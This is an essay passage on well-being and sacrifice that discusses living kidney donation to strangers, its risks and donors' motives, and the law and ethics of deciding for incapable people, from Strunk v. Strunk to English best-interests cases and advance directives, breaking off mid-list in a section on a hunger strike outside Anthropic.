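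Meaning isn't one of Hooker's five goods, and his test is difficult to apply to it. We would have to imagine a second doctor with the same pleasures, friends, knowledge and freedom, who saved as many children but whose life was less meaningful. It is hard to say what she would be missing. If she doesn't love her work, the difference may just be how much she enjoys it. If her clinic is less worthwhile, she has achieved less. This suggests that "meaning" is mostly another name for some of the goods already on the list, and that counting the clinic as both an achievement and a source of meaning counts it twice. Wolf could answer that the doctors differ in whether the activities they love are also the worthwhile ones. Hooker wouldn't accept this as a further benefit, since he thinks the items on his list benefit people even when they come separately.

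When the two-lives comparison doesn't give a clear answer, Hooker asks whether we feel sympathy for someone whose life lacks the thing in question. He thinks we feel sorry for people without friends or achievements, but not for people who fail to live morally good lives, and he tentatively concludes that moral goodness is not a separate part of well-being.

Suppose that for the doctor's last five years the malaria tablets she gave her patients were counterfeit, and that she died without finding out. She would still have answered every question in the 2013 survey the same way. Yet most of us would feel sorry for her as well as for her patients. Hooker discusses a similar case, in which an amateur detective spends five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. If our sympathy is a reliable guide, success in something worthwhile is good for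 a person even if it makes no difference to how she feels.

Metz could reply that we feel sorry for the doctor because her life had less meaning, not because she was worse off. Hooker assumes that sympathy for someone makes sense only if we think their life lacks something that would benefit them, and someone who thinks meaning is a separate value has no reason to grant this. Still, it seems natural to say that the counterfeiters did something bad to *her*. People usually talk about harm this way, which makes Hooker's conclusion more plausible than Metz's in this case.

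So the doctor's success probably makes her life better for her, and she may be better off than her happiness score suggests. It doesn't follow that she is better off than she would have been in the capital, because her pain and loneliness also count. Hooker thinks each good benefits a person less the more of it they already have, so someone with many achievements and no friends would benefit greatly from a first friendship. If he is right, the doctor would gain much more from a colleague she could talk to in the evenings than from another successful year at the clinic.

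## People who give a kidney to a stranger

Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger does it in one operation, while the doctor in the poor district gave up comfort gradually over thirty years. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring what kidney donors lose, which nobody could do for the doctor. The number of Americans who give a kidney to a stranger rose from 20 in 2000 to 545 in 2024, according to *The Ultimate Medical Drama*, while more than 90,000 people were on the waiting list for a kidney.

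One donor, a psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander, gave a kidney in October 2023 and described the process in *My Left Kidney* (2023). He belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and several people he knew there had already donated. He didn't think donating was an efficient way to do good. He estimated that a donation produces 10 to 20 years of healthy life, counting both the recipient and the further transplants it makes possible, and that spending $5,000 to $10,000 on mosquito nets in malarial parts of Africa would do about as much.

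He went ahead partly because he wanted, just once, to do a good thing that would make people like him more. He also wanted to feel "unreservedly good" about something, since his other efforts to help left him wondering whether he had miscalculated. And he wanted to campaign for the government to pay kidney donors, which seemed hypocritical if he hadn't donated a kidney himself.

### Two hospitals, one history

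Alexander first applied to the University of California, San Francisco. Staff asked him whether he was sure, whether he would regret it and whether anyone was pressuring him. When they asked why he wanted to donate, he mentioned effective altruism, and they usually needed no further explanation. After five months of interviews, blood tests and scans, the hospital turned him down because of his mild childhood obsessive-compulsive disorder, which he had told them about. He protested that the condition had hardly troubled him for twenty years and that he now treated patients who had it. Staff suggested six months of therapy, after which he could reapply.

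Weill Cornell in New York, another well-regarded hospital, considered the same history and accepted him. Its staff were concerned only that he sometimes prescribed himself a drug for anxiety, so he got the same prescription from another psychiatrist. By this time, Alexander wrote, he had forgotten his altruistic motives and was "fueled entirely by spite" towards the first hospital. The story of the rejection comes from him alone, and he was furious, so he may have left out some of the first hospital's concerns.

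A few decades ago, most hospitals would probably have rejected him without any tests. Surgeons took kidneys from living people almost only when the recipient was a close relative, and many doctors saw an offer to a stranger as a sign of mental illness. They had some reason for caution, because the surgeon injures a healthy person who accepts the risks of surgery "without direct therapeutic benefit" (*Clinical Outcomes, Risk Communication, and Follow-Up After Living Kidney Donation*, 2026). A mother who gave her son a kidney at least benefited from his survival, but someone who gave one to a stranger seemed to get nothing, so doctors suspected a hidden explanation such as guilt, delusion, a craving for attention or a secret payment.

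This suspicion makes sense if everyone always pursues their own good, because then a person who gives something away for nothing must be confused or lying. Butler's reply to the selfishness argument applies here too. If people can simply want a stranger to live, the offer can be explained without assuming illness. Some people who make the offer may be ill, and a clinic has to find out. But it can't learn from a childhood diagnosis whether the adult understands the risks and is choosing freely.

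Clinics also have a good reason to ask about motives, even though the donor's motive makes no difference to the kidney. Someone who donates in the hope of lifelong gratitude may regret it if the recipient never writes. Alexander reports that 95% of donors say they would do it again. His impression is that those who wouldn't had mostly given to a relative and found that it made the relationship awkward, or had learned that the recipient died.

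### What the operation costs

Massie (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, examined the records of 164,593 Americans who gave a kidney between 1993 and 2022. Thirty-six of them died within 90 days. The rate was about 3 deaths per 10,000 donors until 2012, then fell to 0.9, or five deaths, from 2013 to 2022. With so few deaths, the true recent rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2 per 10,000. Over the whole period, men died about four times as often as women. Donors who already had high blood pressure died about five times as often as those who didn't, though this comparison depends on three deaths.

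Alexander's girlfriend at the time, who didn't want him to donate, worked out that the scan clinics use to check a donor's kidneys might be more dangerous than the surgery. The scan delivers about 30 millisieverts of radiation. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's risk of dying from cancer by 5 percentage points, so the scan would kill about one donor in 660, far more than die from the operation. The rule assumes that small doses do harm in proportion to large ones, which scientists dispute. Alexander asked for an MRI scan, which uses no ionizing radiation, and the doctors agreed.

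Donors usually leave hospital after two or three days and return to normal life within three to six weeks, according to *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* (2025). Alexander left after three days, began gradually returning to remote work a day later and flew across the country after a week. Then a urinary infection incapacitated him for a few days.

Over the following months the remaining kidney takes over part of the lost work. *Long Term Outcomes in Living Kidney Donors Over 30 Years* (Krättli, Buess and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,863 Swiss donors. On a standard measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, the typical donor scored 96 before the operation, 62 a year later and 66 after ten years. This is enough for a healthy person, but it leaves less spare capacity if disease damages the remaining kidney.

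To find out how often that happens, researchers have to choose whom to compare donors with. Donors have less kidney failure than the general population, but only because clinics turn away people with poor kidneys. Muzaale, Massie and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of End-Stage Renal Disease Following Live Kidney Donation*, therefore also compared them with people healthy enough to have donated. *Assessing Renal Function for Kidney Donation. How Low Is Too Low?* gives the resulting estimates of how many people in every 10,000 will have kidney failure in their lifetime:

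| Group | Kidney failure per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Healthy people who did not donate | 14 |
| Donors | 90 |
| General population | 326 |

Donating a kidney adds about 76 cases of kidney failure per 10,000 donors, or one for every 130. Donors are still less likely to have kidney failure than most people around them, but about six times as likely as if they had kept both kidneys.

The lifetime figures are projections, since Muzaale and colleagues had followed the typical donor for less than eight years. Krättli and colleagues cite a later review that found a similar increase, about fivefold, but rated the risk of bias in the studies it covered as moderate to critical. One likely source of bias is that most donors give to relatives and may share an inherited disease that ruined the relative's kidneys. *One size does not fit all* notes that in a Norwegian study, all nine donors whose kidneys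 failed were blood relatives of their recipients. In the American data, Alexander found that donation added about 34 cases of kidney failure per 10,000 over 15 years among donors related to their recipients and 15 among the others, though this difference could be due to chance. People who give to strangers probably face less risk than the average donor, but nobody knows how much less.

Three national studies from 2026 suggest that most of the trouble comes late:

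- In Switzerland, three of the 1,863 donors went on to need dialysis, all of them more than 20 years after donating.
- Wyld and Wyburn (2026) found that three of 5,291 Australian donors had needed dialysis or a transplant, none of them within ten years.
- Torigoe, Tsuyuki and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of dialysis initiation within 20 years after living kidney donation*, estimated that about 1.1% of Japanese donors start dialysis within 20 years, and that over half of the recorded cases came later than that.

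Japanese donors are older than most, with half aged 60 or over when they donate, and the estimate relies on incomplete records. None of the three studies compared donors with equally healthy people who kept both kidneys, so they can't show how many of these cases donation caused. The Swiss and Australian results are reassuring about the first two decades, but a typical donor in either study had been followed for only 11 or 12 years, and a 30-year-old donor may live another fifty.

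Donors who become pregnant are also more likely to have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. NIHR's *living kidney donors have only a very small increased risk* reports about three extra cases for every 100 donors who become pregnant.

### What sets donors apart

*Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (2026) mentions that the reasons people give researchers for donating a kidney to a stranger range from religious faith to a philosophical belief in doing the most good overall. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has looked for what these donors have in common. She began with psychopathy, a condition marked by indifference to other people's suffering. People with psychopathic traits respond weakly to frightened faces and tend to have a smaller amygdala, a brain structure that helps people recognise and react to fear. Marsh and her colleagues wondered whether the donors would be at the opposite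 extreme.

In 2014, researchers scanned the brains of about 20 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and a similar number of people who hadn't. The donors had a larger right amygdala, even after adjusting for brain size, and responded more strongly to fearful faces and less strongly to angry ones, as *Psychopathy to Altruism* recounts. This fits the idea that donors are unusually sensitive to distress. But with about 20 people in each group, a few unusual brains can change the result, and the researchers scanned the donors only after they had donated, so they couldn't establish whether the differences came first. Later work has only partly supported the finding, and *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (2025), a review of brain studies, describes the results for the amygdala as mixed.

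*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019) tested more directly whether donors feel what other people feel. Donors and controls lay in a scanner while they waited for pain and felt it, and while they watched a stranger do the same. Compared with controls, donors had more similar brain responses to their own fear of the coming pain and to the stranger's. Donors also showed more empathy than controls during the pain at first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers asked everyone to empathise. Perhaps other people can respond to a stranger's pain as donors do but usually don't unless asked.

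Brain scans can't show whether donors give from sympathy, meaning that other people's fear hurts them, or from what Sen called commitment. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found some evidence of commitment when they gave moral questionnaires to 61 donors and 58 similar controls. The donors cared more about preventing harm and agreed more strongly that we should help people impartially. They were no more willing than controls to hurt one person for the benefit of many. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the two groups did not differ in their basic values. So the difference seems fairly narrow, and clinics have no reason to expect donors to be unusual in every way.

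A larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (2023), covered 347 people who had taken serious risks or made serious sacrifices for others, including 27 who had won medals for heroic rescues. The researchers chose people who had already done such things because volunteers in a laboratory may act generously just to look good. They also tested for recklessness, which might have explained both the rescues and the operations. Unselfishness characterised all six groups of altruists, both in their personalities and in how they made decisions that affected other people.

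### Does giving make the giver happier?

In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 to spend that day. They told some to spend it on themselves and the rest to spend it on others. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference. The result became famous, although it was barely statistically significant.

Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the experiment with 133 students, who each received $10. The researchers committed to their plan in advance and used the original measure, which combined a question about overall happiness with ten questions about feelings such as excitement and pride. On this measure, people who spent the money on others were no happier than people who spent it on themselves. On a separate question about how happy they felt immediately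 after spending the money, those who spent it on others scored higher, 4.36 out of 5 against 4.04. But the researchers had not planned to rely on that question, so it is weaker evidence.

The original researchers pointed out that the new study was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Their own larger replication, which Kim and colleagues summarise, had 730 participants. Some bought a bag of treats for themselves, and others bought an identical bag for a sick child in hospital. Those who bought for a child were happier, and the evidence was much stronger than in 2008. Because the bags were identical, the difference could not have come from people buying nicer things as gifts. The researchers also ran two studies in which people recalled a time they had spent money. One found no clear effect, and the other, with 5,199 people, found a small one.

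*Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated* reports that, in surveys across 136 countries, people who had given to charity in the past month were more satisfied with their lives. That could be because satisfied people give more. Taken together, experiments on giving suggest that small gifts probably cheer givers up a little for a short time. But no experiment can assign people at random to give away a kidney, and we can't assume that a larger gift brings proportionally more happiness.

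### Three claims about donors

People often say that donors "get something out of it". They could mean that donors feel good afterwards, that they donated in order to feel good, or that they lost nothing by it. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

Most donors seem to feel good about donating. Alexander woke from surgery content and proud, though he attributed this mostly to the painkillers. But donors can feel good about donating even if it harmed them. The donor who wrote *my kidney donation*, about giving a kidney in 2024, was proud and grateful, though according to an automatic summary of the post, the donation led to the end of a long relationship. The 95% who would donate again may likewise mean that donating was worth the harm it did them. Overvold's father, who died so that his sons could go to college, would presumably have made the same choice again too.

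Feeling good after giving doesn't show that people gave for the sake of the feeling. The 2025 review of brain studies found that brain areas involved in reward are consistently active when people give, and linked this to a "warm glow" from doing good. But Butler's point about hunger also applies here, because a donor who didn't care whether strangers lived or died would get no glow from saving one.

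Alexander is a harder case, because he says he wanted the feeling. He asked the hospital not to tell him how his recipient got on, since he was happy to assume that all was well and news could only make things worse. But if the hospital had given him a scar and a false belief that he had saved someone, and left his kidney in place, he would have felt just as proud without the risk. Few donors would choose this in advance, for the same reason that many people would refuse Nozick's experience machine. They want their pride to come from actually helping someone.

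Donating a kidney leaves people physically worse off. They lose about a third of their kidney function and a few weeks of ordinary life, and they take on a small risk of losing much more. Whether they are worse off overall is harder to say. As a rough illustration, if kidney failure is as bad for a donor as losing 20 years of good life, then 76 extra cases per 10,000 donors amount to an average loss of about eight weeks. The risk of dying in surgery adds a day or two, even for a donor with 40 years ahead of them. Including recovery, the average donor would lose about three months of good life. The 20-year figure is invented and probably too high, because most failures happen late in life and American donors whose remaining kidney fails go to the top of the waiting list for a new one.

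A donor who spends decades being glad to have saved a life could easily gain more than that. On Overvold's definition, which requires a loss of well-being, this donor made no sacrifice, though they were still generous and took a risk for someone else. But that loss is an average, and it falls unevenly. Most donors lose a few weeks, while about one in 130 loses years, and nobody knows before the operation who it will be. Pride may comfort that person, but it is unlikely to make up for dialysis.

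It would therefore be a mistake for clinics to justify taking the kidney on the grounds that donors benefit. On that reasoning, they should turn away someone who understands the risks perfectly, doesn't expect to feel better for it and donates simply because she thinks she should. She is the kind of person Sen had in mind when he described commitment, and her reasons may be more stable than those of someone hoping to feel better. It makes more sense for a clinic to ask whether she understands what she may lose, whether anyone is pushing her and whether the danger is low enough for a surgeon to accept. Surgeons have to be satisfied about the danger for their own sake as well as hers, because they will be operating on a healthy person. They can reasonably refuse an applicant with bad blood pressure, however sincere the offer.

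Turning donors away can harm them too. The first hospital may have believed it was protecting Alexander, and it did spare him the operation. But he had wanted to donate for years, and he described being turned down over an old diagnosis as one of the most humiliating things that had ever happened to him. A hospital concerned only with his health would have had no reason to count that as a harm.

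## Strunk v. Strunk: deciding for someone who cannot decide

A clinic can ask a would-be kidney donor whether she understands the danger and is choosing freely. In 1969, doctors in Kentucky needed a kidney from Jerry Strunk, who couldn't fully answer either question. He was 27 and lived in a state institution. He had an IQ of about 35 and a speech defect that made him hard for strangers to understand. His brother Tommy, a 28-year-old railroad worker, was dying of kidney disease, and doctors had tested the whole family and found that only Jerry was a suitable donor.

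Their mother agreed to the operation, but the hospital also wanted a court order. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky allowed the transplant by four votes to three. The majority accepted a lower court's finding that the operation would benefit Jerry as well as Tommy, because losing his brother would harm Jerry's well-being more than losing a kidney.

### How a loss became a benefit

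The family's lawyer described the trial in a law journal article, *Organ Transplantation with an Incompetent Donor* (Savage, 1969). He wrote that he conceded from the start that the judges should refuse the transplant unless it would be good for Jerry, so he had to argue that what looked like a sacrifice would benefit Jerry.

He had good evidence. The mother testified that Jerry insisted on Tommy driving him to and from the institution, and that Tommy had taught him to ride and fish. Once the parents died, only Tommy would be left to visit him. The state's mental health department said that Jerry might feel guilty if his brother died. A kidney from Jerry had a 90% chance of still working after two years, compared with 40% for one from a dead donor. If Tommy's life depended on the first transplant, giving the kidney more than doubled Jerry's chance of still having a brother two years later.

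The risk to Jerry seemed small. The majority quoted estimates of 5 in 10,000 for the operation and 7 in 10,000 for the years afterwards. Modern research suggests the second figure was much too low, since donating adds about 76 cases of kidney failure per 10,000 donors. Jerry was also in more danger than other donors. Dialysis was scarce, so doctors had to choose who received it, and the lawyer the court had appointed to protect Jerry got a witness to admit that the hospital would probably refuse him dialysis or a transplant if his remaining kidney failed. The majority opinion doesn't mention this admission.

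Even so, the finding was plausible. Jerry would probably spend his life in an institution and had one close companion, Tommy, so it was reasonable to accept roughly a 1% risk of kidney failure for a much better chance of keeping him. The evidence was weakest on how long losing Tommy would harm Jerry. The psychiatrist thought Jerry would grieve much as anyone would, but wouldn't predict his feelings years ahead. Judge Steinfeld, who dissented, called such opinions "nebulous". He also claimed that everyone knows a six-year-old is not greatly affected by the death of someone close, a claim few parents would accept.

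More troublingly, this argument makes it easiest for judges to approve taking organs from the loneliest people. Tommy's visits mattered so much because Jerry had almost nobody else. If the institution had given Jerry a fuller life with several close friends, the case for taking his kidney would have been weaker.

*Time* magazine headlined its report "A Brother's Sacrifice", although the court had approved the operation because it thought Jerry would not be worse off. Jerry told the psychiatrist that Tommy was sick, that the plan was to "give kidney" to help him, and that it would hurt. He also thought that two and two made three. The psychiatrist concluded that Jerry couldn't give informed consent but did understand that giving a kidney was meant to help. Surgeons operated in October 1969, and both brothers were home for Christmas. Savage wrote that it had been Jerry's one chance to be "of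 real service to a person he loved". This justification differs from the one Savage had argued in court, and it would still apply if Jerry had been sure to forget his brother within a week.

### Transplants that judges refused

Later courts often refused to allow such transplants. In *In Re Richardson* (1973), heard by the Louisiana Court of Appeal, a father sued his wife to make her consent to a transplant from their son Roy, who had an intellectual disability, to their daughter. He argued that the daughter would look after Roy when the parents died. The judges thought this too speculative to count as a benefit.

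In *In Re Guardianship of Pescinski* (1975), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether Richard Pescinski's kidney could be given to his sister Elaine, a mother of six who would soon die without a transplant. Richard had spent about 16 years in psychiatric care with severe schizophrenia. Nobody could show that he would gain anything from Elaine's survival, so the majority refused. Justice Day dissented, objecting that the ruling condemned Richard to be "always a receiver, a taker, but never a giver". He also called the evidence of benefit in the Strunk case "pretty thin soup", and thought it a poor basis for deciding whether someone should live.

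Day would have allowed the transplant because the normal ties of family meant that Richard, if competent, would most probably have agreed. The trial judge had called this conclusion inescapable. But Richard's competent brother, Ralph, had the same ties to Elaine and refused to donate because he had a dairy farm to run and nine children at home. He was entitled to refuse, and his reasons were respectable. His refusal shows that nobody could be certain what Richard would have done. Day thought he was crediting Richard with "the finest qualities of his humanity", but competent people can decide for themselves whether to show those qualities.

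In 1990 the Illinois Supreme Court heard the case of Jean Pierre Bosze, a 12-year-old with leukaemia. His father wanted his three-year-old twins tested as possible bone marrow donors. Their mother refused because, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), a transplant would expose them to pain and a slight risk of dangerous complications from the anaesthetic. As Wooster notes in *Curran v. Bosze*, the twins had met their half-brother only twice, for a few hours each time. The judges refused to order the tests, although they accepted that Jean Pierre would almost certainly die.

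These rulings are consistent with the one in Kentucky if only benefit to the donor matters. Jerry adored his brother, while the twins barely knew their half-brother. But this standard also implies that Elaine's need for a kidney, however desperate, mattered only through its effect on Richard.

### Two standards for a surrogate

A surrogate decides for a person who lacks decision-making capacity. The surrogate chooses what is best for the person under the best-interests standard, and what the person would have chosen under substituted judgment.

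The Kentucky judges combined two standards, what the person would have chosen and what is in his best interest. They called their doctrine substituted judgment and traced it to English property cases. In one, from 1840, an earl had become mentally incapable and his old servant had to retire. The Lord Chancellor granted the servant a pension from the earl's money because he was satisfied that the earl would have approved. But the Kentucky judges approved Jerry's operation because it was in his best interest, without asking what he would have chosen.

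They had little alternative. The earl had been an adult with habits and opinions before his illness, but Jerry had been disabled all his life, so asking what he would choose with ordinary intelligence meant asking about a man who never existed. The Illinois court faced the same difficulty with the twins. It had accepted substituted judgment for adults who had lost capacity, but three-year-olds have no settled values from which anyone could infer a decision.

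For people who once had values of their own, the standards conflict when those values called for sacrifice. Suppose a retired teacher gave a tenth of her income to famine relief for forty years and now has severe dementia. Under substituted judgment, her guardian should keep giving. On a narrow reading of best interests, he should stop, since she no longer knows the charity exists and may need the money for nursing. Or suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood, because he believes God forbids it, is now confused and bleeding. A surrogate who asks what he would have chosen will refuse the transfusion, but one who asks what will do him most good may well accept it, overriding the values he has lived by.

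### "Best interests" in English law

English judges once used substituted judgment for property. They imagined that the person had a brief lucid interval and asked what he would do with his money before relapsing. Parliament replaced this in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* with one standard, best interests, for every kind of decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase. Section 4 instead lists what a decision-maker must do, which includes:

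- considering whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
- involving the person in the decision as far as possible;
- considering the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity;
- considering the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision, and anything else they would be likely to take into account;
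- consulting carers, relatives and anyone the person has named.

The official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that the best-interests test is objective, not a substituted judgment, and that no factor has automatic priority. They also mention that capable people often consider family obligations when they decide how to spend money. So the decision-maker must weigh an incapable person's concern for others, even though the final question is what is best for that person.

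In the Court of Protection's *G (TJ)* (2010), Mr Justice Morgan had to decide what this meant for an elderly woman he called Mrs G, whose adult daughter wanted to keep receiving maintenance from her money. Mrs G would never know about the payments, so nobody could justify them by their effect on her feelings, the way Savage had justified the transplant. Morgan gave no weight to an argument from an earlier case that it is good for people if their families remember them as having done the right thing, because Mrs G wasn't doing anything and her son might not agree that the payments were right.

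He approved the payments because she would have wanted to make them. He held that a person's "interests" in the Act include more than self-interest, and that altruistic wishes can count even if the person never learns that they were respected. Since nothing weighed against her wishes, they settled what was in her best interests.

This is a humane result, but it changes the meaning of "best interests", which ordinarily suggests what is best *for* someone. A hedonist would say that the payments didn't benefit Mrs G. Some desire theorists would say that they did, but Morgan didn't rely on any theory of well-being. He was respecting what Sen would have called her agency, and "best interests" was the only term the statute gave him for that. It would be clearer to say that the court followed her values without reducing her welfare.

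There was no cost to Mrs G because everyone agreed that her daughter could receive only money left over after cautious provision for Mrs G's own care. Other judges have also protected the person's own needs. In *Re JDS*, a young man had received damages for clinical negligence, and the person managing his money wanted to put some of it into a trust, mainly for his parents. Goldsmith, in *Tied up*, concludes that the court is unlikely to authorise gifts from such awards. According to the New Law Journal's *Court of Protection—Damages* (2012), this is because the purpose of the compensation carries great weight. By contrast, Wards' *Court of Protection authorises £6 million 'gift' to son* describes a judge who approved large gifts from a 72-year-old woman with dementia. The judge accepted that some people might see the son's actions as "self-serving", but was satisfied that his mother would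 have considered making such gifts herself.

David James, a professional musician, spent months in intensive care in 2012 after an infection, a stroke and a cardiac arrest. Doctors asked a court for permission to withhold three harsh treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. He could no longer decide for himself, but he still kissed his wife, turned the pages of a newspaper and smiled. His family said he had fought his cancer and would fight this too. The trial judge refused. Two weeks later, after James had declined sharply, the Court of Appeal gave permission, and he died on 31 December.

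His widow took the case further, and the UK Supreme Court used it to explain the Act in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). Lady Hale, writing for the court, rejected the approach of two appeal judges who had in effect asked what a reasonable patient would want. She held that the test's purpose is to consider matters "from the patient's point of view". Recovery could therefore mean returning to a life that James himself would think worthwhile, even if he was not in good health. She added that his wishes need not prevail, since even capable patients can't always have what they want. She also held that the appeal judges had reached the right result, because his condition was so much worse by the time they ruled.

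In 2020 the Court of Protection heard a case very like Jerry's, *A NHS Foundation Trust v MC*. MC, an 18-year-old with learning difficulties, was the only suitable stem cell donor for her mother, who had leukaemia and about a year to live. The transplant would give her mother a 43–45% chance of surviving five years. MC would need four injections, which might cause a few days of flu-like symptoms, and several hours connected to a machine. Mr Justice Cohen considered what her mother's survival would mean to MC, as the Kentucky judges had done for Jerry, but he also gave weight to MC repeatedly telling doctors that she wanted to help. The testimony Savage quotes shows that Jerry understood the kidney was meant to help Tommy, but not whether he wanted to give it.

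Cohen was right to count MC's wish. MC couldn't follow the details, but she knew that her mother was ill and that she might be able to help, and a wish to help requires little more than that. It remains uncertain how far an English court would go, because the gifts from Mrs G's surplus cost her nothing and MC risked little. If MC's mother had needed a kidney, a judge would have had to weigh a generous wish against a real danger, and section 4 doesn't fix how much weight each should get.

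### Margo

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that respecting someone's earlier values could require much larger losses. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discussed a medical student's account of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to change from day to day. She painted the same simple picture over and over and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

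Dworkin asked his readers to suppose that Margo, years earlier, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, and antibiotics would cure it. Dworkin's answer to whether she should be treated depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest, by which he means whatever makes a life go better for someone. People have *experiential* interests in things like enjoying a sandwich or watching a football match. Their *critical* interests, such as raising children well or finishing an important piece of work, come from their convictions about what makes a life a success, and they think it would be a mistake not to care about them.

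Margo's experiential interests favour the antibiotics. But Dworkin argued that she could no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her critical interests were still the ones she had when she signed the document. If she had thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, prolonging them was bad for her, however much she enjoyed them. He concluded that doctors should respect the document, both because she had the right to decide and for her own good. He admitted there might be other reasons not to let a happy woman die.

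So Dworkin's claim goes further than Morgan's about Mrs G. Morgan followed a wish without having to decide whether doing so benefited her, while Dworkin thought that letting Margo die could be *better for her*. A hedonist must reject this, and so should anyone who holds that a fulfilled desire benefits only a person who still has it.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that Dworkin exaggerated how much people care about the shape of their lives. Many people take life as it comes, and others don't want their earlier plans to control them. People who sign advance directives may also know little about dementia and imagine it as constant misery, and Margo can't revise hers after finding that she is not miserable. Dresser added that dementia may change someone so much that it is doubtful whether the signer has any more authority to refuse the patient's medicine than a stranger would.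 This last argument is the weakest, because people who fear dementia fear it for themselves, and a daughter visiting Margo is still visiting her mother. The point about ignorance is stronger, and it gives a reason to trust a directive more if the signer had nursed a parent through dementia.

In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's claim about what patients lose. She argued that people can value something without being able to survey their whole life. On her account, they value it if they think it is worth caring about and that they would be wrong to stop. One of her examples, a man known as Dr B, had Alzheimer's and took great pride in helping a psychologist with his research. He dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He couldn't have told the story of his life accurately, but he clearly distinguished worthwhile activity from killing time.

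For patients like him, Jaworska thought, carers should act on the values they still have. If Margo would be ashamed to stop painting, or thinks the pictures matter, she has present values to set against the document. If she merely enjoys painting, Jaworska's argument doesn't apply, and the choice is between her present pleasure and her past convictions.

English law gives Margo's document more force than a relative's account of what she used to say. As Lady Hale noted, doctors may not give a patient treatment that she refused in a valid advance decision. But the refusal lapses if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and lawyers could disagree about whether eating sandwiches contentedly counts.

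### How well relatives guess

Most people never write such a document, so doctors ask the family. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers had described hypothetical illnesses to the patients, asked which treatments they would want, and asked the surrogates to predict the answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with about half for a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than relatives the law would have appointed.

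Talking beforehand doesn't seem to help surrogates much. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested this with 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates read the patient's written instructions before predicting the patient's choices, and some also discussed the instructions with the patient, but neither step made them more accurate. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own preferences than to the patient's, so a daughter who would want resuscitation tends to believe that her father would too.

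These choices were hypothetical, and patients sometimes change their answers. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies, more than 70% of patients' preferences stayed the same over time. Nobody can perfectly predict an answer that the patient might change next month, so part of the 32% error is not the family's fault.

Inaccuracy is a serious objection to substituted judgment if its only purpose is to make the choice the patient would have made. But many patients also care about who decides. A man might want his wife to decide even if she would get his choice wrong and a stranger would get it right, or he might want her to choose whatever she can best live with. That second wish is about her welfare, and testing how well she predicts his choices doesn't measure whether she has respected it.

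### Letting software guess

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys of similar people to estimate what an incapable patient would want. Earlier work suggested that it might do as well as relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues had found in 2007 that a simple rule predicted patients' choices about as accurately as their surrogates did. The rule was to treat if there was at least a 1% chance that the patient would regain the ability to reason, remember and communicate.

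A rule based on what most people want is least reliable for people with unusual values. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients would refuse blood for religious reasons, as many Jehovah's Witnesses do. A predictor that always answers "accept" would be right for 97% of patients and wrong for all 30 who would refuse. A rule that assumes everyone chooses as the majority does would also be wrong about nearly everyone who has given a kidney to a stranger or left half their savings to famine relief.

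Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version that might avoid this. Developers would train a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on records of their past medical decisions. The model could then answer questions as the patient might have. It is meant to help surrogates, who could compare its prediction with their own. It would not be influenced, as a daughter might be, by a wish to keep the patient alive or the prospect of an inheritance. But it would learn partly from what the patient chose to write down, and someone who often posts about courage may be frightened in hospital.

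Researchers can test a predictor only on people who can still answer. They have to extrapolate its accuracy to people who can't, who may have changed in ways their emails don't record. A high overall score would not be enough, so a developer should also report how well the predictor does for people whose commitments require sacrifice, and which mistakes it makes. Wrongly predicting that someone would refuse treatment could kill a person who wanted to live, whereas the opposite mistake can often be corrected by stopping treatment later.

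Even with a perfect prediction of what a patient would have wanted, a surrogate would still have to decide whether to follow it. Dworkin and Dresser already agree about what Margo would have wanted before her illness but disagree about whether to honor it. A predictor would also have little data on Jerry Strunk, who left no letters or past decisions. The best evidence of what he cared about came from the people who knew him and from asking him.

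## The hunger strike outside Anthropic: commitment or crisis?

Unlike Jerry Strunk, Elliot Callender can explain for himself what he cares about. On 23 November 2026, Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. He wants Anthropic to "stop doing RSI" (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and each new version is better at making the next. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the protest. Callender reached his tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

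Callender published eight conditions and said that any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products;
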